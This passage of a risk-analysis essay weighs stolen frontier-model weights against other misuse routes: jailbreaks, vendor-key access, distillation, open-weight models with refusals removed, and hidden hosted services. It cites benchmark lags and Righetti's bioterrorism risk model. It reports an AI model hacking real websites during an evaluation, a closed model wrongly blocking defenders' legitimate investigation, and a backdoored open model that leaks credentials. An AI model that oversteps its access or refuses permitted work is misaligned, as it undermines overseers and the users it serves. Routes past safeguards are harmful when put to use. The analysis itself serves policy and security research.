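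In this case detection was slow and depended on a tip, though the response was fast. Anthropic reviewed the logs and thinks the contractors probably didn't use the model for biological weapons. thezvi agrees, and would worry much more that someone used it to train a competing model.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a similar case in April. A group gained access to Mythos Preview partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and partly because the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks and still had access at the time. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. This may be the incident disclosed in August, but nobody has confirmed that.

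Contractors got further than the professional criminal who attacked thirty companies in search of a pre-release model. They used a flaw in a vendor arrangement and didn't need to get around the classifiers. thezvi concludes more generally that when someone claims to have got around a developer's classifiers, there is a good chance they found a place where the classifiers weren't running. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps in their own systems.

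### Copying a model through its answers

An individual who wanted a private copy of a model without a break-in could try distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers. This would take a very large number of answers, a capable model to train on them, and the hardware and skill to do the training. Ten billion tokens of answers (an invented but modest amount) would cost $50,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, which is five times the lone professional's budget before any spending on training. A developer would also be likely to notice one account collecting so much text, so the distiller would need many accounts. The guards would block the dangerous answers, and a person who could get past them could just read the answers and skip the training. Companies with their own researchers and data centres are better placed to do this. The only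 case in Anthropic's September report that involved a Fable or Mythos model was one of distillation.

### Comparing the routes

The comparison below assumes an attacker who wants months of help with a known biological weapon. The detection entries are judgements, because no developer publishes the share of misuse it misses.

| Route | Cost in money, skill and time | Duration of access | Capability retained | Chance of detection |
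|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, guarded model | Free and easy, but Anthropic knew of none between May 2025 and February 2026 | Until the developer repairs it | Usually reduced | Moderate |
| Public jailbreak, weaker model without guards | Free and easy | Probably months | That of the weaker model | Low to moderate |
| Jailbreak found alone | Little money, high skill, probably months of work | Until the developer or a tester finds the same weakness | Usually reduced, often a lot | High during the search, lower afterwards |
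| Jailbreak bought privately | Probably thousands of dollars, plus criminal contacts | Until the seller or another buyer reports it | Usually reduced, with a risk of fraud | Moderate to high at the time of purchase |
| Stolen or leaked ordinary key | Little money, some skill | Three weeks to a month in known cases | Full, except for what the guards block | Moderate |
| Trusted-user exemption | A suitable job or an exempt user's key; possibly years for a novice | As long as the job or key lasts | Full | Moderate to high |
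| Harmless-looking questions | A subscription and good knowledge of the subject | No fixed limit | Full for each question, but the user has to combine the answers | Low |
| Feedback platform without guards (closed April 2026) | None, since the job was paid | Up to eleven months | Full, apart from trained refusals | Very low at the time |
| Vendor key to Mythos Preview (closed April 2026) | A contractor's job and the skill to exploit a flaw | About two weeks | Full, apart from trained refusals | Low until someone reported it |

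## Downloading an open-weight model instead

Someone who can't get past a hosted service's safeguards can download an open-weight model for free, without stealing anything or having any hacking skill. According to the substitution argument, a stolen model therefore adds only the help it gives beyond what a downloadable one would. If the two would help a person almost equally, the theft adds little, however dangerous the stolen model is.

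The difference also shrinks over time, because the stolen copy stays the same while developers keep publishing better open-weight models. Once one of these matches the stolen copy, anyone can download a model as capable as the thief's. If open models closed the gap at a steady rate, the thief's average advantage over that period would be half its initial size. An attacker with no deadline could also wait for a comparable open model instead of stealing one.

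This argument covers only the risk that theft adds, so it can be correct without being reassuring. If open-weight models could already help a novice start a pandemic, theft would add little because most of the danger would exist without it. Similarly, Tse and colleagues warn developers who publish weights that each release may add little risk compared with what is already available, while a series of releases adds a lot.

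### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single capability index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months and 8 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

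Four months is probably an underestimate. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a science newsletter, points out that Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of bootstrap samples, which are recalculations on randomly redrawn data. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, might count as having caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older. Epoch's best estimate of Kimi K2.6's score is 151.6, below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5, but the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

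Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models from early and mid-2025.

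The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, reached the same conclusion as AISI about the short cyber tasks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), but rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The newest comparisons on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also show lags at the long end of the range. In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind, and in September it found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning.

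It's hard to say whether the gap is growing, because these results come from different tests. The results also depend on the test set-up. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, objects that CAISI and Epoch both test models with simple standard tools instead of the coding software the models trained on. Overall, the best open-weight models seem to be roughly four to seven months behind the closed models that developers have released.

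An open model can also be only a few months behind and still score far below the best closed model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which matched an earlier closed model's score of 51 on another widely used index. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The best closed score had jumped during those months, and the lag doesn't show how long open models will take to make the same jump.

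### Why an average can mislead

Nobody needs a model's average ability to carry out an attack. They need particular skills, and the gap varies enormously from one skill to the next. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and three closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
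| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning browser flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Averaged over these five tests, GLM-5.2 gets 79% of Mythos Preview's score, but on ExploitBench alone it gets 37%. All the models score close to 100% on the mathematics test, so it can't separate them, and including such easy tests makes any average gap look smaller.

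A thief who wanted help developing exploits would therefore gain much more from Mythos Preview than the average suggests, while one who wanted answers to science questions would gain much less. CAISI ran the closed models with their external safeguards switched off, so the comparison is a fair guide to what a thief would get.

The gap doesn't matter if the open model is already good enough for the job. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases, so a single release would use the whole budget of RAND's amateur. The result shows that a skilled individual can get this sort of help today without stealing a model. It doesn't show that an amateur could do the same, because Epoch's researchers know far more than an amateur.

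### What is known about biology

AISI says nobody should draw conclusions about other skills from its cyber results. No one seems to have measured, in months, how far closed models lead in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models' lead at around four months, but that figure is for general capability.

In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, a closed model, on 322 virology questions, many about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. The evidence for open models is less direct. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored within 1.5 points of the closed model Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, physics and chemistry, a difference smaller than the margin of error. So the best open models probably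 know most of the textbook science that the best closed models know. They may still be worse at troubleshooting, which is closer to what a novice needs.

The older uplift trials are useful here because open-weight models have overtaken the closed models of mid-2025. On Epoch's index, Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.7 and OpenAI's o3 147.3, all below the open-weight Kimi K2.6. In Anthropic's planning trial, Opus 4 more than doubled the scores of people's plans. If general ability is a reasonable guide to biological ability, anyone can now download a model that would help about as much with a written plan, so someone who wants that level of help has no reason to steal weights.

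By the same reasoning, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is a better guide to today's open-weight models than to closed ones. Its results suggest that an open-weight model from early 2026 would give a novice at most a modest benefit in the laboratory. But this inference depends on the same assumption, and a general index is weak evidence of who can grow a virus.

Open models are also less likely to refuse. SecureBio gave models dangerous biology prompts that it thinks they should refuse. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. A person who downloads a model may therefore not have many refusals to remove.

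### Who can run the largest open models

The best open-weight models are about as hard to host as a stolen frontier model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. By the earlier memory formula, it would only just fit on a server with eight B200s, even at 4 bits per parameter. Hosting it would cost the same as the eight-accelerator server described earlier, about $6,240 for a novice's 39 sessions.

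In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues infer from costs like these that the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They divide users into four groups:

- ordinary users, who run a model as they find it and use published jailbreaks;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on one server;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully;
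- well-resourced actors, who have data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

But they also say that the interaction between the groups matters more than any one group. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. This is already common with open models in general. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", meaning somebody has edited out the refusals. So an ordinary user doesn't need the expertise to modify a model. The remaining barrier is the cost of running it, and there are two replies to that.

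First, the user can pay somebody else to run the model. Several companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, and Epoch's data include test runs through two of them, Fireworks and Together. Open models are also cheap to use this way. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated attacks would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

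At the same average price per token, the 4 million tokens of a novice's eight-week project would cost less than $2 with GLM-5.2 and about 5 cents with DeepSeek. The true cost would be somewhat higher, because agents reread much of their text at a discount, which lowers the average, but it would still be trivial. The user gives up some privacy because the host can keep records, and the host can also filter requests. A thief can't easily use such a service, because no reputable company would knowingly host a stolen frontier model. The open model is more convenient in this respect, even if it is less capable.

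The second reply is that models of a given ability keep getting smaller. Puri (2026) measured this in *Small models, big threats*, a RAND study from January, using data on more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. Then, for each date, Puri found the 25th-percentile size of the models that had beaten a given average, which is the size that a quarter of them were smaller than. For an average score of 35%, this size fell roughly tenfold in a year.

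If the same rate applied to a model as capable as Mistral Large 4, an equally capable model a year later would have about 105 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 55 GB of memory, which a powerful desktop computer has. A stolen copy would stay the same size, so the thief would still be renting a server when other people could run an equally capable model at home.

But the tenfold figure is for a fairly low level of ability. The top score on the leaderboard was 52%, and many of the strongest models of the time weren't on it. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned some small models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful. The model size needed for frontier-level ability may shrink more slowly, although Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier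 or less.

For some harms, small models may already be enough. Puri estimated the computing power needed to run campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and deceptive emails on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. He did not show that models this small are good enough for the campaigns to succeed. Still, anyone planning a fraud of this kind would have little reason to steal a frontier model.

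Hosting costs therefore do little to stop a person who only wants answers and is willing to let a hosting company see the questions.

### Models withheld from general release

The substitution argument is weakest for models that the public can't use. Developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so measuring open models' lag only against released models understates what a thief could gain. For example, if a thief took a model three months before its release and open models matched it six months after release (both figures are hypothetical), the thief would have a nine-month lead.

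Claude Mythos 5 is an important example because Anthropic restricts access to it and thinks it could significantly help people make known weapons. For hacking, the closest public evidence comes from CAISI's tests of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points and GLM-5.2 by 35.8. GPT-5.5 did better on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. But an attacker who needed working exploits would have found nothing comparable to download.

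AISI says the jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026 were among the largest it has seen, and that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. The first evidence suggested they wouldn't do so immediately. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. It failed the hardest levels of ExploitBench.

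A few months' lead may also be worth more in hacking than in biology. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. A thief with a withheld model could attack during that time, while someone who waited for an equally good open model might find the weaknesses already fixed.

It is less clear how much a thief would gain in biology. GLM-5.2 was nearly level with Mythos Preview on the graduate-level science questions and 8.5 points behind on the olympiad problems. Both gaps are far smaller than the one on ExploitBench, yet Anthropic believes its newest model has crossed an important threshold in biology. The tests may miss whatever makes Mythos 5 more useful to a weapon-maker, in which case stealing it could add a lot. The best open-weight models may instead be close to the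 same threshold, in which case theft would add little, and the bigger problem would be that anyone can download a model almost as dangerous. A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by giving some novices the best open-weight model and others a Mythos-class model without safeguards.

### The case for open weights

Open-weight models also do a lot of good, so the risk of misuse alone doesn't show that developers should stop publishing weights. AISI's researchers use them for safety work that requires access to a model's internals, and users can build on a model that no company can change or withdraw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that publishing the weights of some models could enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed could seriously hinder open science or concentrate power.

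Defenders need capable models too, and closed services sometimes refuse to help them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies one of them as GLM-5.2. A trusted-user exemption could have solved the same problem, but a company under attack can't wait for approval.

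In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

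Open models have real defensive uses, as Delangue argues, but Papadatos is right that these don't cancel out the offensive ones. The balance probably differs between fields. A company can use an open model to find and fix its own software flaws within days, but there is no similarly quick way to use one against a new pathogen. Theft, unlike publication, gives the thief the dangerous abilities without giving honest researchers and defenders anything.

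Some developers now release open-weight models in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened its hosted service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release, along with stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones, because nobody can take back published weights. If other developers follow this advice, the most dangerous abilities will take longer to reach models that anyone can download. That would make attacks by individuals less likely overall, but it would also lengthen the period in which a stolen closed model has no free equivalent. Developers of closed models would therefore have more reason to guard their weights.

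## Using weights that someone else stole

A capable thief could steal a model's weights, and other people could then use the copy without breaking into anything. In variant 6 on Anthropic's list of threats, the thief creates a version without safeguards that is "relatively widely available", and one of its users is planning a weapon.

In this two-step case, the thief has already got the weights out of the developer's systems for everyone, and may also have found hardware, got the model running and removed its refusals. What remains for the user depends on how the thief shares the model:

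| How the thief shares the model | What the user still has to do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the files | Find hardware, get the model running and remove any remaining refusals | Ask websites to delete their copies, but not reach the copies on people's disks |
| Sells the files privately | The same, plus find the seller, pay, and trust that the files are genuine | Very little until a buyer or seller talks |
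| Runs a hidden hosted service | Find the service, pay, and let the operator see the questions | Look for the servers and try to get them shut down |

Someone who uses stolen weights also doesn't need the skill to steal them. Anthropic's claim that its weights are hard to steal does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. A novice belongs to none of these groups, so the exclusions hardly affect the risk that a novice steals the model, but a novice could use a copy that one of them had stolen.

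### What a hidden service would involve

At the round prices used earlier, a server with eight accelerators costs $40 an hour, or $53,760 for eight weeks of continuous use. Split among 300 customers, that is $179 each before the operator's profit. If each customer asked 900 questions over the eight weeks, about as many as a regular participant in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and got answers of 1,500 tokens, the server would have to generate about 84 tokens per second on average. One server could probably manage that, because it can generate many answers at once.

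But any of those 300 customers could report the service or lead the police to it, and serving fewer people to reduce that risk would raise the price for each. An operator who trusted only ten people would have to charge each of them $5,376, not much less than the $6,240 a novice would pay to rent the same hardware alone for 39 sessions.

The operator could save money by using other people's machines. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes criminals who search the internet for AI models that their owners have left unprotected, then use them to plan attacks while the owners pay. These criminals use whichever model they find, however. To run a stolen frontier model, they would have to take over a server with roughly a terabyte of accelerator memory and load the weights onto it. The owner of such an expensive machine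 would probably investigate the sudden increase in use.

The customers take risks too. Someone who buys time on a hidden service can't be sure that the police or a security company isn't running it. The security company Symantec learned how these criminals work by setting up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The criminals sent it their entire set of instructions, including definitions of around 74 tools. Customers also can't easily check that they are getting the stolen model, and at least one criminal group has already sold "Claude" access that led to a different model.

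Someone who buys the files doesn't have to send questions to a stranger, but the seller may have tampered with the files. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a small open-weight model. A trigger caused the model to hand over the user's credentials. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which proves that a file matches the one its developer published. The developer of a closed model hasn't published a file to compare against, so the buyer has to trust the seller.

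### Which thieves would share

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* goes through reasons someone might steal a frontier model. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, but it's a useful starting point because most of the motives in it would give the thief a reason to keep the copy secret.

A state might want the model for its own AI research. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be the most valuable for this, because it could help a lagging country catch up. Anthropic has such a model, called Model 2, and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi thinks stealing it would be extremely bad. But a state that published Model 2 would give its rivals the same advantage. It would also reveal the theft, which could harm its diplomatic relations and would lead developers to improve their security,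 making a second theft harder.

Criminals who use a stolen model for their own break-ins also have reason to keep quiet about it. Once the developer knows about the theft, it can use its own copy to find the weaknesses the criminals are likely to find, and warn the companies at risk.

A thief who wants money might try to sell the model. Banerjee imagines that a state might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but doubts that they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. A state that paid this much would presumably not want the seller to share the model with anyone else. Individuals would be much less attractive customers because they have less money, any of them could expose the seller, and the first buyer could undercut the seller by reselling the files.

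Banerjee also argues that a thief couldn't make money from a public hosted service, because the developer has more hardware and can charge less. If the stolen model was unreleased, the developer could release it and take the customers back. This argument is convincing for ordinary customers, but less so for people the developer would refuse to help, who might pay extra for a model that would help them. A developer that is withholding a model because it is dangerous also can't release it to win customers back. However, the thief would still be competing with free open-weight models for a small and risky group of customers.

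A thief motivated by ideology is the most likely to publish the weights, because someone who believes that everyone should have access to powerful models gains nothing by keeping one secret. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that hacktivists with limited skills could break into a frontier developer, but an employee who shared their beliefs might not need to break in. A thief who wants notoriety might also publish, because releasing the files would prove the theft even if the developer denied it.

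Some thieves might publish the weights to hurt the developer. A rival could do this to destroy the commercial value of a closed model, though it would be in serious trouble if the leak were traced. Extortion seems more likely to me. Criminals who steal a company's data often threaten to publish it unless the company pays, and the threat only works if they sometimes carry it out. If a developer refused to pay, a gang that had stolen its weights might well publish them. The criminal who tried to reach a pre-release version of Claude had already attempted extortion elsewhere.

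Thieves can also lose control of what they steal, so an intelligence agency that stole a model might fail to keep it secret even if it intended to. In 2017, a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly came from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, other attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

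Two well-known leaks give some idea of what happens once weights get out.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. The leaker probably had approved access or got the files from someone who did.

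Meta sent takedown notices, including one to the software site GitHub about a tool for downloading the weights. The notices could get pages removed, but they couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded. Within about ten days of the leak, programmers had got the smallest LLaMA model running on a laptop. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, that July.

The second leak began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model Mistral offered only as a hosted service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the model. He said Miqu was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2.

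The watermark may have helped Mistral identify its model, but it couldn't undo the leak. Mensch didn't publicly demand the files' removal, and suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral. Only compressed versions had leaked, but users soon converted them into a format easier to fine-tune.

Meta and Mistral had given the LLaMA and Miqu files to outsiders, and at least one person then passed them on, so neither leak involved a break-in at a frontier laboratory. Both models were capable, but neither was the best of its time, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak. A developer that keeps its best weights on its own tightly controlled systems is much better protected against this sort of leak. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about how likely a theft is, but much better evidence about whether a developer can recall leaked weights, because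 both developers knew about the leak within days and neither could reverse it.

### Would the developer notice and shut it down?

In February 2026, Anthropic judged variant 6 unlikely, partly because it expected to notice a widely available copy and shut it down. Anthropic redacted some of its reasoning for public safety, so outsiders can't check which detection methods it relies on.

If a thief published the files, the developer would almost certainly notice, and it could also prove that the model was its own. Banerjee suggests training the model in advance to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which the developer could then type into any suspicious model. This also works for a hosted service if the developer can find it and get an account, but the developer might never learn of a private service with ten customers.

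The users' conversations would not expose the service either, although conversations did expose the biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover that misuse partly because it oversees the system its models run on.

Anthropic has sometimes been slow to notice problems even in its own systems, as with the contractors' access to Mythos Preview. thezvi adds that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents when it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. Neither failure involved stolen weights, which Anthropic probably watches more closely, but a hidden service on somebody else's server should be harder to notice than either failure.

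Once the developer has found a service, it can get the service shut down by going to the police or to the company that rents out the servers, and customers then lose access immediately. Even if the service reappeared elsewhere, it would be unreliable for someone who wanted months of help. A person who needed only one session could still get it before the shutdown.

Users keep the files after the developer has acted, so Anthropic's argument is much weaker when the thief publishes the weights. Anthropic would notice quickly but could do little about the copies. Takedowns would still help a bit by keeping the model off the most convenient websites, and reputable hosting companies would refuse to run it. But takedowns wouldn't stop someone determined enough to plan a mass murder from looking for a copy.

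The size of current models does more to limit the damage. The 0.61 TB compressed version of Mistral Large 4 would take only about 14 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, but running the model is much harder than running LLaMA. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest LLaMA model needs about 33 GB of memory, which fits on a good desktop computer. Large 4 has about 16 times as many parameters, so most people would have to rent a server or accept much heavier compression. A published frontier model would therefore spread far more slowly among casual users than LLaMA did.

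This is less of a barrier for the individual in Anthropic's threat model, who might be willing to spend a few thousand dollars. Volunteers could also lower the barrier over time by compressing the leaked model, removing its refusals and writing instructions for running it, as they already do for open-weight models. Some might be discouraged because the weights were stolen, but many people worked on LLaMA and Miqu after those models leaked.

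Anthropic is probably right that variant 6 is unlikely, but thieves' motives are a better reason to think so than Anthropic's ability to shut the model down. The states and criminal groups most capable of stealing the weights usually have the most to lose by sharing them. The exceptions are insiders who want to publish for ideological reasons and extortionists whose victims don't pay. A takedown would not undo the damage in either case.

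A thief could also share the files privately with a few people. The developer might never find out, and there would be no public link to remove. But very few potential attackers would get a copy, so the danger would depend on who received it. A copy shared among computer enthusiasts would be much less worrying than one shared within an extremist group.

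## Calculating how much risk theft adds

A person who wants a stolen model can try to steal it or hope that somebody else does, and neither is likely to work. To compare these routes with each other and with those that need no theft, we have to multiply several small probabilities, most of which are guesses. The calculation is still useful because some of its conclusions hold even if the guesses change greatly.

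### GovAI's model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how likely it is that one person, or a group of up to five, will cause an epidemic with a virus they have made. It was published by GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. The paper is a good example of how to get from a test of an AI model to an estimate of deaths, though it isn't about stolen weights.

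Righetti multiplies six factors:

*expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic*

"People" means those with a given level of education who could afford the equipment. Laboratory success is the chance that such a person could make a known virus if nobody interfered. Operational success is the chance that they would also get the materials, avoid the police and release the virus. Intent is the share of people who would put at least a month of effort into such an attack in a given year. An epidemic is an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 deaths.

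These are the central estimates for a world without much more helpful AI:

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Intent, per million people a year | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 0.3 | 0.0059 |
| Bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

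The last column is the product of the others. The three groups together come to about 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, which matches the paper's headline figure. (Some of the paper's tables label the operational figures as the share of people who fail, but the text and the arithmetic treat them as the share who succeed.)

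Nobody has ever deliberately caused an epidemic in this way, so Righetti estimated the inputs from historical cases, comparisons with other events, and surveys. For intent, Righetti looked for people with science degrees who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have, and found about two cases in 30 years. Righetti also compared such attacks with publicly known attempts to assassinate US presidents. For laboratory success, Righetti drew partly on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Their answers on laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude.

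Righetti then supposes AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11%, and helps them write satisfactory attack plans. An AI this good would presumably help other people too, so Righetti doubles the biologists' laboratory success rate to 40% and raises everyone else's to 1%. Righetti also doubles the intent of the two less expert groups, because more people might try something that looked achievable. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any new safeguards.

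Biologists account for about three quarters of the attacks in the first calculation but about a fifth in the second, because AI has made so many science graduates capable. This is the main reason to worry about how AI helps novices, who are each unlikely to succeed but very numerous.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without the AI and 0.6% with it. These were reasonably close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. Righetti's own 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%.

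It isn't clear that any model provides as much help as this scenario assumes. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues didn't find an increase of ten percentage points, but it used models from mid-2025.

### From AI in general to a stolen model

Anthropic defines uplift in its threat report as how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it. Righetti makes a similar comparison, between a world with very helpful AI and a world without it. Applied to a stolen model, this comparison would exaggerate the effect of the theft, because a person who couldn't get the stolen model would use something else. The formula for theft therefore subtracts what the same person could have done by the next-best route:

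*added successes a year = would-be attackers × chance that a given attacker gets a usable stolen model × (chance of success with it − chance of success by the next-best route)*

A model is usable if the person can run it, without its refusals, for as long as the project needs it. Multiplying the result by the average harm per success gives the expected harm that theft adds.

Here is an example in which all the inputs are invented:

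- There are 100 would-be attackers a year.
- Each has a 1.5% chance of success with the stolen model and a 1.0% chance by the next-best route.
- Each has a 0.01% chance of stealing the model personally.
- There is a 2% chance each year that someone else steals the model and leaks it.
- If it leaks, 20% of the attackers are able to use it.

The stolen model raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point, or 0.005. Direct theft therefore adds 100 × 0.0001 × 0.005 = 0.00005 successes a year, or one every 20,000 years. An attacker's chance of getting a usable model through the leak is 2% × 20% = 0.4%, so the leak adds 100 × 0.004 × 0.005 = 0.002 successes a year, or one every 500 years.

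The leak adds forty times as much risk as direct theft. This ratio depends only on the chance of getting the model, which is 0.4% through a leak and 0.01% through direct theft, because everything else in the formula is the same for both. For direct theft to add as much risk as the leak, one in every 250 would-be attackers would have to steal a frontier model personally, which seems far too many for people who mostly can't hack. The ratio is more sensitive to the chance of a leak. The people most capable of stealing weights usually have reasons not to share them, and if the yearly chance of a leak were 0.05% instead of 2%, the two routes would add the same risk.

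Both kinds of theft add very little to the risk that exists without them. If each of the 100 attackers has a 1.0% chance of succeeding by the next-best route, there would be one success a year on average, and the two kinds of theft together would raise that rate by about 0.2%.

Righetti's estimates provide a rough check on the invented inputs. Multiplying the number of people in each group by their intent gives between two and three would-be attackers a year worldwide, or about five in the AI scenario. On that basis, 100 would-be attackers is much too high for epidemic terrorism. The invented chances of success are more realistic, because about 1.1% of attempts in the AI scenario end in the release of a virus.

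Righetti also estimates that a released virus has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic with about 2.5 million deaths, which averages 500,000 deaths per release. With five attackers and the other inputs as before, the leak would add about 50 expected deaths a year and direct theft would add about one. The next-best routes would account for 25,000. These totals combine careful guesses with invented ones, so their proportions are more meaningful than the death counts.

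### Changing the inputs

The table below changes one input at a time. The second column gives the successes that would happen with no theft at all.

| Change to the example | Successes a year without theft | Added by direct theft | Added by the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |
| Chance of success with the stolen model is 3.0% | 1.0 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| A jailbreak of the same model gives a 1.49% chance | 1.49 | 0.000001 | 0.00004 |
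| Next-best route gives only a 0.5% chance | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
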